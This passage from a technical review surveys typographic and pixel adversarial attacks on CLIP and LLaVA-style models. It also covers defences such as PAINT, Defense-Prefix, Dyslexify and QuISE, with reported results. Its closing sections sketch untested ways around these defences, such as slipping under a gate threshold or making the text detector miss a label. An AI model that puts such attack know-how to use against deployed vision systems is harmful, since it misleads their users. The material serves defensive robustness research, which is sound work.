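Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images and text together matters more than scale alone. Their results don't separate the two, because every encoder trained without captions had also seen far fewer images. An encoder trained adversarially on billions of images without captions would be a fairer test.

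### Why adversarial training fails on an ordinary encoder

Two attempts to skip the compute-intensive first stage and apply adversarial instruction tuning to a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP failed. Wang and colleagues got what they call a completely crashed model. Malik and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and used three PGD steps at 4/255. On clean images, the average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Robustness also fell. Under a standard APGD attack at 4/255, question-answering accuracy went from 14.0% to 8.4%, and under the stronger attack at 8/255, the captioning and question-answering scores were both zero.

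For example, suppose an attacker can perturb a photograph of a cat and one of a truck so that the frozen encoder gives both the same output. The language model then can't tell the two images apart, so training pushes it towards vague answers that fit either image, or towards guessing from the question. That lowers accuracy on clean images too. Because the encoder hasn't changed, the attacker can still exploit whatever use the model makes of the image.

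Feature measurements fit this account. Malik and colleagues found that in ordinary LLaVA, the features of an attacked image and its clean version had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with about 0.95 in their robust model. When it started from AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points.

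The frozen encoder can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues' model crashed even though their method normally lets the encoder change. FARE shows that fine-tuning can make ordinary CLIP robust, but it trains the encoder directly on the encoder's own output. When the training signal passes through a language model first, it may be too indirect, or the learning rate too low, to repair the encoder before the language model adapts to bad input.

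The two teams also disagree about whether to update an already robust encoder during instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues update it, while Malik and colleagues recommend freezing it because updating it lowered their captioning score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues don't report a version with a frozen encoder, so it is unclear whether Δ²LLaVA would have done better with one.

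Malik and colleagues had more success defending a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP by adding random noise to each incoming image. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to levels comparable with robust models, even when the attacker optimised against many noisy copies of the image. They caution that the defence does not extend to attackers with full knowledge of it. Like the test-time defence MAC, it also does little against a misleading note, because it barely changes the features of images without a pixel perturbation.

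### Encoders that can read have not faced misleading labels

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues report results on RTA-100, SCAM or any similar test. The training losses give some reason to expect weak typographic robustness. Like CLIP's original training, contrastive training on web captions rewards the encoder for reading text in images, and the perturbations teach it to read reliably under pixel noise. The captioning loss in ΔCLIP's training has the same effect. An encoder trained this way could follow a misleading word more consistently than ordinary CLIP does, because small perturbations no longer disturb its reading.

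ΔCLIP's better object recognition should help it resist typographic attacks. It recognises far more of the ObjectNet photographs than FARE does, so the correct label should outscore the wrong one by a larger margin before the misleading word is added. If weaker object recognition explains the audit's low scores for robust CLIP, ΔCLIP should do clearly better than FARE on RTA-100. If it doesn't, ΔCLIP probably responds more strongly to text than FARE does.

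Testing these encoders could also show whether poor reading explains the HADES results in Malik and colleagues' *Robust-LLaVA*. AdvXLCLIP-H reads almost as well as ordinary CLIP, so if HADES also succeeds less often against a LLaVA with this encoder, poor reading can't be the reason.

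## PAINT, Defense-Prefix and other training against misleading text

The encoders in the previous section resist pixel noise, but their makers did not test them on misleading labels. From 2022 to 2024, several teams trained CLIP to ignore written words by changing the image vector, the encoder's weights, the class descriptions or the pre-training data. The better methods recover much of the accuracy lost to added words, but lower accuracy on ordinary images by one to three points. None of these methods also trains against worst-case pixel perturbations, and there seems to be no published test of the resulting models under pixel attacks.

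### A projection that removes spelling

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) first tested CLIP's reading by having it match pictures of single words to the correct string out of 20,000. It was right for 76% of real words and 62% of random letter strings, which had most likely never appeared in its training photographs. CLIP therefore seems to process spelling partly separately from meaning, so it might be possible to remove the spelling and keep the rest.

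Their defence is a matrix $W$ that reduces CLIP's vectors from 512 numbers to 256. Each training example has five parts: an ImageNet photograph $x$, its label $y$, a word as text $t$, a picture $p$ of that word, and the photograph with the word pasted on, $x'$. With $\ell(a,b)$ for CLIP's contrastive loss on the projected vectors of $a$ and $b$, the full loss is

$$L=\ell(x,y)+\ell(x',y)+\ell(x',x)-\ell(p,t)-\ell(x',p)-\ell(x',t)+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|.$$

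The added terms pull the photograph with the word towards the clean photograph and its label. The subtracted terms push images of the word away from the word itself, and the final version keeps only one of these subtracted terms. The last term makes the rows of $W$ perpendicular and of length 1, so that the projection discards some directions without distorting the others. Removing this last term lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 50.4% to 12.9%.

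Unmodified CLIP scored 56.7% in the same test, so the projection lowered accuracy by about six points. On photographs with added words, the projection raised accuracy from 33.0% to 40.6%. Given a photograph with a real word on it, CLIP picked out the right word 62.6% of the time, and the projected model did so only 0.2% of the time. Added text still lowered the projected model's accuracy by ten points, perhaps partly because the letters cover some of the object. On 180 photographs of household objects with misleading notes, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%.

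### PAINT: averaging old and new weights

PAINT (patching with interpolation) is a general method for repairing a weakness in CLIP without damaging its other abilities. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, tested it on several tasks, including typographic attacks. They pasted wrong class names onto scene photographs from SUN397 and fine-tuned the image encoder to give the correct class anyway. The text encoder stayed frozen and supplied the class vectors. This resembles TeCoA, except that the image contains a random wrong word instead of a pixel perturbation.

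Fine-tuning alone tends to harm accuracy on other tasks. PAINT therefore averages the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

If a weight is 0.80 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after, PAINT with $\alpha=0.35$ sets it to $0.65\times0.80+0.35\times0.60=0.73$. PAINT does this for every weight in the encoder and chooses the $\alpha$ with the best average accuracy on held-out images from the old and new tasks.

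A made-up example shows why moving only part of the way to the fine-tuned weights can be enough. On a photograph of a cat with a note reading "dog", the original model scores "dog" 2 points above "cat", and the fine-tuned model scores "cat" 4 points above "dog". If scores changed in proportion to the weights, the averaged model would have "cat" ahead by $0.65\times(-2)+0.35\times4=0.1$. On an ordinary photograph that the original model gets right by 2 points and the fine-tuned model gets wrong by 1, the averaged model would be right by $0.65\times2-0.35\times1=0.95$. The averaged model would therefore classify both photographs correctly, while the other two models each get one wrong.

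Ilharco and colleagues measured a similar pattern, although scores in a deep network don't change in proportion to the weights. When they patched a ViT-L/14 on satellite images, $\alpha=0.2$ raised accuracy from about 60% to 96.6%, with no loss on ImageNet. Larger values added less than three points on the satellite images and eventually lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than four.

To test typographic attacks, the team photographed 110 objects with misleading notes. Patching ViT-L/14 on the synthetic images raised its accuracy on these photographs by 41 points, although the patching data included none of their classes. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. Larger models were more susceptible to the notes before patching, but patching helped them more.

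### Defense-Prefix: one new word for the text encoder

Azuma and Matsui leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. They learn one vector, which acts as an invented word, and insert it before each class name: "a photo of a [DP] dog". Let $p$ be CLIP's class probabilities with the ordinary descriptions and $p^{\text{DP}}$ those with the extra token. The loss for a photograph $x$ and its copy $x'$ with a wrong word is

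$$L=-\log p^{\text{DP}}(y\mid x')+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p^{\text{DP}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \lambda=3.$$

The first term rewards the correct class on the attacked copy. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and keeps the answers on the clean photograph close to CLIP's. Average clean accuracy falls from 61.6% to 55.4% without the second term, but by less than one percentage point with it.

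A change to the text can fix a problem in the image encoder because the image vector for a dog with a "mouse" note still contains evidence of the dog. The ordinary text vector for "mouse" matches both mice and the printed word, and the token apparently shifts it away from the printed word. One token works best, and with three, clean accuracy falls to 47.3%.

Training needs one graphics card and 100 ImageNet classes, and stored image vectors remain valid. The idea also works for object detection. Adding a token to RegionCLIP, a detector built on CLIP, raised its detection score from 25.0 to 41.0 on images with a misleading word in each object's box, and the score on clean images stayed the same. In that test the detector received the correct boxes. When it had to find the objects itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

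### The three methods on the same encoder

Azuma and Matsui compared all three defences on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. The first two numeric columns give average accuracy in per cent over ten datasets, first on the original images and then with a wrong class name added by a program. The last three give accuracy on real photographs with misleading labels: a 171-image set from Materzyńska and colleagues, 110 photographs from Ilharco and colleagues, and RTA-100.

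| Method | Clean | Added word | Drop | Materzyńska photos | PAINT photos | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| Projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 12.1 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 57.6 |
| PAINT, α = 0.35 | 59.6 | 49.9 | 9.7 | 53.2 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 16.7 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

The projection's low accuracy on synthetic text comes mostly from poorer object recognition. Adding a word lowers its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 17 for Defense-Prefix, so it suppresses text better. But it also loses 12 points of accuracy on clean images, and its clean accuracy on car models falls from 58.7% to 40.3%. Reporting only accuracy under attack would hide this loss, as it did in the audit of pixel-robust encoders.

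PAINT is best on synthetic text and worst on two of the three photo sets. In this comparison, the same kind of program generated both PAINT's training images and the synthetic test images, so the fine-tuned encoder may have adapted to their fonts and colours.

However, the table probably understates what PAINT can do. In the table, PAINT gains 8 points, or nine images, on Ilharco and colleagues' photographs, but they measured a gain of 41 points. They used a larger encoder, different training photographs and a validation procedure to choose $\alpha$, whereas Azuma and Matsui report a single $\alpha$ on a small encoder.

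### Preferring the object's caption to the word's

Preference optimisation comes from chatbot training, where a person marks which of two answers is better. *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) applies it to CLIP. For a photograph $x'$ with a misleading word, the better answer is the caption naming the object and the worse one is the caption naming the word.

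Let $m_\theta(x')$ be the object caption's score minus the word caption's score in the model being trained, and $m_0(x')$ the same gap in the original CLIP. One version of the method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), uses the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=m_\theta(x')-m_0(x'),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Because the text encoder is frozen, $h$ has a simple form:

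$$h=\frac1\tau\,\big(f_\theta(x')-f_0(x')\big)\cdot\big(w_{\text{object}}-w_{\text{word}}\big).$$

Training thus moves the image vector away from the word's caption and towards the object's. At the start $h=0$ and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=1$, the value Afzali and colleagues used, the loss is only 0.05 once $h$ reaches 3, so the gradient shrinks and the model stays near the original. But the model can still be wrong when the loss is almost zero. If CLIP had favoured the word by 5 points, an improvement of 3 leaves the word ahead by 2.

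A second version, IPO, uses the loss $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which targets an improvement of a fixed size. The third, KTO, treats each caption separately as desired or undesired. All three add a term that keeps predictions on clean images close to CLIP's. They also average the weights over the course of training, including the original weights, much as PAINT does.

The next table uses the same encoder and eight of the ten datasets. The figures for PAINT and Defense-Prefix are Azuma and Matsui's.

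| Method | Clean | Added word | Drop | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.7 | 31.3 | 27.4 | 47.2 |
| PAINT | 56.7 | 46.3 | 10.4 | 53.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 57.9 | 40.6 | 17.3 | 58.0 |
| IPO | 55.7 | 51.1 | 4.6 | 65.3 |
| KTO | 57.1 | 51.7 | 5.4 | 62.2 |

KTO is more accurate than PAINT both with and without added words. But 45% of its lead under attack comes from one dataset of satellite images, where it beats PAINT by almost 20 points. On the other seven datasets, the average lead is 3.4 points. How much the preference loss itself contributes is also hard to tell, because PAINT, the nearest comparison, uses a classification loss but also differs in how much it averages weights.

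On real photographs, all three versions beat Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and the Materzyńska photos, but on the PAINT photos they score between 56.3% and 59.4%, below Defense-Prefix's 63.6%. The three versions' scores on the PAINT photos are consistent with a test on 96 photographs but not on 110, so Afzali and colleagues apparently left some out, and the comparison is not exact.

They also trained a version that changes only a matrix placed after the encoders. A user can strengthen or weaken the matrix's effect without further training by raising its singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions) to a power $t$. As $t$ rises from −4 to 4, the model's output shifts from the written word to the object. Unlike with a fixed projection, the model can still read text for tasks that need it.

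### Removing text before CLIP is trained

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Less is More* that about 40% of the images in a typical web collection contain text. The Apple team trained four versions of CLIP ViT-B/16 from scratch for the same number of steps. The first used all 1.1 billion image-text pairs. The second used only the roughly 700 million pairs where a text detector found no text in the image. The third used all the images but blurred any text until people could not read it. The fourth used a random 700 million pairs, to separate the effect of removing text from the effect of having less data.

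The attack test used the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, each overlaid with the name of the class that CLIP most often confuses with the true one. The model trained on the full dataset scored 68.7% on the clean photographs and 35.7% on the attacked ones. The model trained on text-free images scored 70.8% and 68.8%.

An added word therefore lowered the filtered model's accuracy by only two points, the smallest drop for any method in this section, and clean accuracy went up. The model trained on a random 700 million images scored 68.2% on clean photographs, so the gain came from the choice of images. One likely reason is that a model that can't rely on text in the images has to match captions to objects, which ImageNet also tests.

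Blurring did less well than filtering. Clean accuracy was 68.3%, and under attack the blurred version did better than the unfiltered models but much worse than the filtered one, possibly because captions often repeat the words in the picture. Blurring then leaves the caption describing text that is no longer visible, while filtering removes the whole pair.

The main drawback of Cao and colleagues' model, which ImageNet accuracy does not capture, is that it may lose the ability to read. They accept this and argue that a separate text-recognition program should do that job. That is reasonable for sorting photographs of animals, but a poor fit for a multimodal language model that has to answer questions about menus and road signs. The method also requires training a new model, whereas Defense-Prefix can protect an existing one.

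### Newer encoders and multimodal language models

These figures are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to how vulnerable models are, because all but Cao and colleagues' results come from OpenAI's 2021 encoders. Westerhoff and colleagues later found that training data, training method and architecture all significantly affect vulnerability, so a defence may help a newer encoder more or less than it helped these older ones. Cao and colleagues likewise found that the weakness depends heavily on the pre-training images.

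The photo sets have changed less than the models. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, from November 2026, still uses the 171 Materzyńska photos and the 110 PAINT photos alongside RTA-100. Misclassifying one of the 110 PAINT photos lowers accuracy on that set by almost a percentage point.

Recent work has also looked for defences that keep the ability to read. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. The encoder was more accurate on ImageNet photographs with misleading words when instructed to ignore text, and it can report the word instead when given a different instruction. Other defences from 2025 and 2026 need no retraining, including Hufe and colleagues' method of switching off attention heads.

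Most of the older methods don't carry over easily to a model like LLaVA. Defense-Prefix can't help, because LLaVA doesn't compare images with class names. The projection acts on the encoder's final summary vector, but LLaVA uses the outputs for individual patches. PAINT and preference optimisation change the encoder's weights, so their effect could reach LLaVA, but Westerhoff and colleagues' encoder swap suggests that robustness may be lost in the transfer.

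### Why pixel attacks should still work

As in the calculation for Fort's stickers, a perturbation can reduce the correct class's lead $m(x)$ by roughly $\varepsilon\sum_k|\partial m/\partial x_k|$, which must stay below $m(x)$ for the model to be pixel-robust. The losses in this section depend only on the model's outputs for particular photographs, with or without a word on them. Two models with the same outputs on those photographs therefore have the same loss, even if one is far more sensitive to tiny changes in them.

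Training against misleading text could help a little against pixel attacks by widening the lead $m(x)$. Suppose the lead is 2 and the sum of derivatives is 2,000. An attacker then needs $\varepsilon=0.001$, about a quarter of one brightness step. If training doubles the lead and leaves the sum unchanged, the attacker needs about half a step, which is still below the usual budgets of one to four steps.

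The case is clearest for Defense-Prefix. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the text vectors of two classes, scaled to length 1, and let $J(x)$ contain the derivatives of the scaled image vector with respect to each pixel value. Then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}=J(x)^{\top}(u_a-u_b).$$

Defense-Prefix changes the class vectors $u_a$ and $u_b$ but leaves $J(x)$ the same as in CLIP. An attacker can still run PGD, using the new class vectors. If a perturbation gives a photograph of a dog the same image vector as a photograph of a truck, no token added before the class names can separate them.

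The learned projection adds one fixed matrix after the encoder, and the attacker can compute gradients through that too. The attacker only has to change the 256 numbers left after the projection, and can use every pixel value in the image to do so. PAINT and preference optimisation change $J(x)$, but nothing in their losses makes it smaller. Filtering the pre-training data leaves CLIP's usual loss on unperturbed images unchanged, and ordinary CLIP has almost no pixel robustness.

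Even against misleading text, PAINT, Defense-Prefix and preference optimisation train on randomly chosen examples, not on the word and placement that do the most damage to the current model, so they are closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training.

These are all predictions from the design of the methods. No paper seems to have measured the pixel robustness of a CLIP model after any of these defences, so we don't know how robust the defended models are, or whether training against words makes pixel robustness slightly better or slightly worse. One could test this with little compute by running APGD at 1/255 and 4/255 on each defended model, with the gradient passing through the token or projection, and comparing the results with those of the original CLIP.

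Afzali and colleagues came closest in a separate experiment, where they used their preference loss against PGD, generating new perturbations during training and treating the attacker's target class as the worse caption. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 62.9% accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 21.9% at 4/255, with clean accuracy of 98.4% and 97.3% respectively. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 256, so the test set may have been a single batch. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack.

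The same form of loss can therefore train a model against either kind of attack. But Afzali and colleagues trained a separate model for each attack. They did not test the model trained against misleading words on PGD attacks, or the PGD-trained model on misleading words, and they did not train one model on both kinds of image.

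## Dyslexify and other defences that suppress text without retraining

PAINT, Defense-Prefix and most of the other methods in the previous section train on images with misleading words. Newer defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and either block the written word inside the model or edit it out of the picture. On images with misleading words, the best of these outperform Defense-Prefix on average, and most lose about a percentage point or less of accuracy on ordinary photographs. But they can make a model much worse at reading, which object-recognition tests don't measure. Nobody seems to have tested these defences against pixel perturbations or added one to a pixel-robust encoder.

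### How Dyslexify finds and removes text heads

A Vision Transformer processes the image patches together with an extra vector, the class token, which becomes CLIP's vector for the whole image. Information can move from the patches to the class token only through attention heads, so Hufe and colleagues looked for the heads that carry information about written words.

They first checked where in the network the word reaches the class token. They trained two linear classifiers on the class token at each layer, one to name the object and one to name the word. The images were photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, each with a wrong class name pasted on. Accuracy on objects rose gradually through the layers. Accuracy on words stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model.

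Dyslexify then gives each head $h$ a score for how much of its attention falls on text:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}A_{h,j}(x)}{\sum_{j}A_{h,j}(x)}.$$

Here $A_{h,j}(x)$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $j$ in image $x$. If the text patches receive a total weight of 0.06 and all patches receive 0.10, the image adds 0.6 to the score. The team added words along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs that had very little text, so that they would know which patches contained text.

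A high score shows only that the head attends to text, so the next step tests each head's effect. A program works down from the highest score, switching off one more head at a time and measuring accuracy on images with and without added words. It keeps the head switched off if accuracy on the images with words rises, and otherwise skips it. The search ends after ten skips in a row, or when the total drop in accuracy on images without added words would reach one percentage point.

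Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still updates the patches, and no weights change.

The table shows the accuracy of five OpenCLIP encoders in per cent. The last column gives results for a simple alternative that Hufe and colleagues also tried, which uses a text detector to find the words and blurs them before CLIP receives the image.

| Encoder | Heads removed | Clean, before | Clean, after | Added word, before | Added word, Dyslexify | Added word, blurred |
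|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

The largest gain is 22.06 points, on ViT-G, with a loss of 0.66 points on clean images. Dyslexify also works on real photographs, raising ViT-L's accuracy on RTA-100 from 54.4% to 71.0%, compared with 62.2% for Defense-Prefix. On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, however, Defense-Prefix reached 82.8% and Dyslexify 60.6%.

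Hufe and colleagues also tested a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. Adding words to the images lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

Blurring the text was more accurate than Dyslexify on all five encoders and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. But the text detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no work after the initial search. The blurring test also used only three standard computer fonts, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note.

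A related method, from *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), changes the activity of about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons to mask the patches that contain the word. When CLIP had to choose between the object and the word, this reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost the same as painting over the text in the image (7.6%).

### Finding the text heads without class labels

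Dyslexify needs labelled images and has to test attention heads one at a time. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published a faster method that needs no class labels. It examines what each head passes on as well as where it attends.

For each head, the method draws many random directions $u$ in the space of the head's output. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight from the class token to patch $j$, and $v_j$ the vector that the head takes from that patch. The method calculates

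$$g_j(u)=a_j\Big(\langle v_j,u\rangle-\sum_k a_k\langle v_k,u\rangle\Big).$$

A positive value means that more attention to patch $j$ would push the head's output further in direction $u$. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ be the average value over the text patches, with negative values set to zero, and $P_{\text{other}}$ the same average over the other patches. The head's score is the average of $P_{\text{text}}/(P_{\text{text}}+P_{\text{other}})$ over all directions and images. Some random directions will align by chance with whatever the head uses to represent lettering.

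The method searches the last fifth of the layers and by default selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In those heads, it moves all the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself. The search uses 1,280 images with added text and takes less than a minute per encoder on one graphics card.

In November, the same team replaced the random directions with learned ones. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to split each head's output into features. It then selects heads in one of two ways. The first applies the July score to these features. The second, the Clarity Score, needs no images with added text. It takes the images that activate a feature most and measures how similar their CLIP vectors are. A feature for Siamese cats activates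 on similar pictures, but a feature for lettering activates on product labels, watermarks and book covers, which otherwise have little in common. A head is therefore likely to be a text head if the images that most activate each of its features are unusually dissimilar.

The November paper also adds a gate that switches off a head only when the head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images. The next table gives average accuracy over five encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. For the edited images, an image-editing model added wrong class names to ImageNet photographs as neon signs, billboards, speech bubbles and similar text.

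| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, full training set | 81.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Dyslexify, small sample | 81.3 | 67.0 | 72.8 |
| July, random directions | 81.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| November, learned directions | 81.1 | 70.8 | 76.7 |
| November, Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| November, learned directions and gate | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.2 |
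| November, Clarity Score and gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |

Learned features did no better than random directions on these tests. The November work adds a selection method that uses no text images, and a gate that reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images. On the largest encoder, the Clarity Score alone lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, and adding the gate reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

The choice of heads matters. When the team switched off random sets of heads of the same size from the same layers, twenty times per encoder, accuracy on the edited images changed by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

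Text confusion rates confirm that the heads carry the misleading word. On RTA-100, the July method lowered ViT-H/14's text confusion rate from 42.0% to 14.4% and raised its accuracy from 53.4% to 76.2%. The model named neither the object nor the word for 9.4% of photographs, up from 4.6%, so removing the word's influence didn't always lead to the right answer.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

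*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* removes individual features instead of whole heads. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 into 49,152 features. The method selects features that become much more active when words are added to an image, along with features that point in similar directions. It then sets these 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero.

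This raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on the PAINT photographs and from 54% to 79% on those from Materzyńska and colleagues, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three datasets. It changes only the text sent to the text encoder, so it can be combined with the first method. Together they scored 73%, 67% and 88%, which is clearly better than Defense-Prefix alone only on the last dataset.

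### QuISE: replacing words and comparing answers

All of these methods need access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't offer for closed models such as GPT-4.1-mini. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edits the image instead.

They first tested what makes the added text harmful, using 600 attacked images and two multimodal language models. With the misleading text in place, the models answered 57.1% of questions correctly. Changing how the text looked, such as by using another font, blurring it slightly or rotating it a little, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

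QuISE therefore replaces the words in four steps:

1. The model lists the text in the image, and a separate text detector locates it.
2. The model selects the pieces of text that might affect its answer to the question.
3. A program makes two edited images, replacing the selected text with two different words unrelated to the question or the picture.
4. The model answers the question for both. If the answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it uses the model's answer for the unedited image.

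Suppose a photograph of a dog has a "cat" label and the question is which animal it shows. If QuISE replaces "cat" with one unrelated word and then with another, the model will probably answer "dog" both times. If the question is which number is on a bus, the edits remove the number, so the two answers will often differ. When they do, QuISE returns to the original answer.

Lu and colleagues measured a recovery rate, the share of attack-caused errors that the defence corrects, and a harm rate, the share of correct answers on attacked images that the defence makes wrong. All figures are percentages, measured on 8,558 attacked images.

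| Model and defence | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defended | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, QuISE | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B, QuISE | 43.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5 8B, QuISE | 33.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, QuISE | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, Dyslexify | 37.2 | 64.8 | 57.9 | 1.9 |

The last row uses the same images but a different kind of model, so it doesn't show which defence is better. More than half of the images come from one dataset, in which a model writes the misleading text. On that dataset, InternVL3.5 reached only 39.2% even with QuISE.

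### The cost to useful reading

ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of reading ability, so Hufe and colleagues also tested their altered encoders on matching pictures of single words to a short list. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on ViT-B and from 65.8% to 35.5% on ViT-L, although clean ImageNet accuracy barely changed for either. The three larger encoders lost 12 to 20 points. Hufe and colleagues advise against using Dyslexify where reading text is useful.

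The larger encoders lost less reading ability for a similar gain in typographic robustness. ViT-H gained 21 points on images with misleading words and lost 12 on word recognition, while ViT-B gained 20 and lost 31.

The November paper leaves the question of how much its defence impairs reading to future work. Its gate preserves accuracy on photographs without text, but probably does much less to preserve reading, because the heads' output is strongest when the picture contains text. The paper also found that, on ViT-B/16, scrambled letter shapes gave nearly the same ranking of heads as real words. The heads thus appear to respond to lettering in general, so switching them off can't suppress misleading labels without also suppressing useful ones.

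QuISE's harm rate of about 1% also leaves out most of the damage, because it covers only attacked images, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the misleading text. Lu and colleagues tested QuISE without an attack on 1,000 questions from TextVQA and ST-VQA that require reading. Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its original score with QuISE, but 40.5% with a single edit and no comparison of answers, so the comparison prevents much of the loss. The remaining loss presumably occurs when the model gives the same wrong answer to both edited images.

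If someone pastes a false price onto a menu and the user asks for the price, the model will often give no consistent answer across the edited images, so QuISE will return to the original answer and repeat the false price. QuISE works best when the rest of the picture contains the answer.

Models that read better are not always less robust. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that LLaVA models with larger language models read better and are also more resistant to misleading words, though they cite a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues that found the opposite. A model could in principle read a label correctly without treating it as the name of the object. The encoder in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, which reads or ignores text depending on its instructions, is a step towards this.

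### Small gains on RIO-Bench

RIO-Bench, from *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda and colleagues, 2025), tests whether multimodal language models can read text in an image when a question requires it, and ignore misleading text and answer from the rest of the picture when it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues report results only for questions of the second kind and for clean images. Models such as Gemma 3 use the vectors of all patches, so for these models the method sets the chosen heads' entire output to zero. Average accuracy on the attacked images rose from 48.2% to 49.8% for Gemma 3 12B and from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B. It stayed at 53.1% for InternVL3.5 14B.

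These gains are much smaller than those on CLIP, and the choice of heads explains little of them. In the November work, switching off the selected heads in Gemma 3 12B raised accuracy on the easy questions from 50.7% to 51.7%, but switching off a random set raised it to 51.8%. The two sets gave equal results on the medium questions. Selecting the heads helped more than choosing them at random only on the hard questions, where accuracy was 46.9% with the selected heads off, 46.0% with the random set off and 46.7% with no heads switched off.

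One likely reason is that the patches containing the word still hold information about its letters. Removing attention heads can keep the word out of the class token, but a language model that receives every patch can still read it. Hufe and colleagues name this as a limit of Dyslexify for models such as LLaVA. Neither RIO-Bench evaluation includes the reading questions, so it is unknown whether, or how much, the defences behind these small gains make the models worse at reading.

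### Pixel attacks still have a route through the model

None of the papers on these defences reports accuracy under pixel perturbations, and the design of the defences gives little reason to expect an improvement. In ViT-B, for example, Dyslexify leaves 136 of 144 attention heads connected to the class token, and an attacker can still run PGD through all 136.

In the example from the previous section, an attacker needs 0.26 of a brightness step to change the answer. If every head contributed equally to the sum of derivatives, removing 8 of the 144 heads would raise this only to 0.27.

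Pixel perturbations might also undo the protection against text in images. The gate measures the strength of a head's output, which is differentiable, so an attacker could search for a perturbation that keeps the output just below the threshold and the head switched on. If a perturbation makes QuISE's text detector miss the label, QuISE keeps the original answer. Both attacks are inferences from how the defences work, and neither seems to have a published test.

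An attacker can adapt a typographic attack to Dyslexify by trying many words on the altered model and keeping the most effective. Hufe and colleagues argue that such an adapted attack isn't feasible because the choice of a word has no gradient, but this search doesn't need one. The November paper names extremely warped and very faint lettering as plausible ways around its defence.

### Adding text suppression to a pixel-robust encoder

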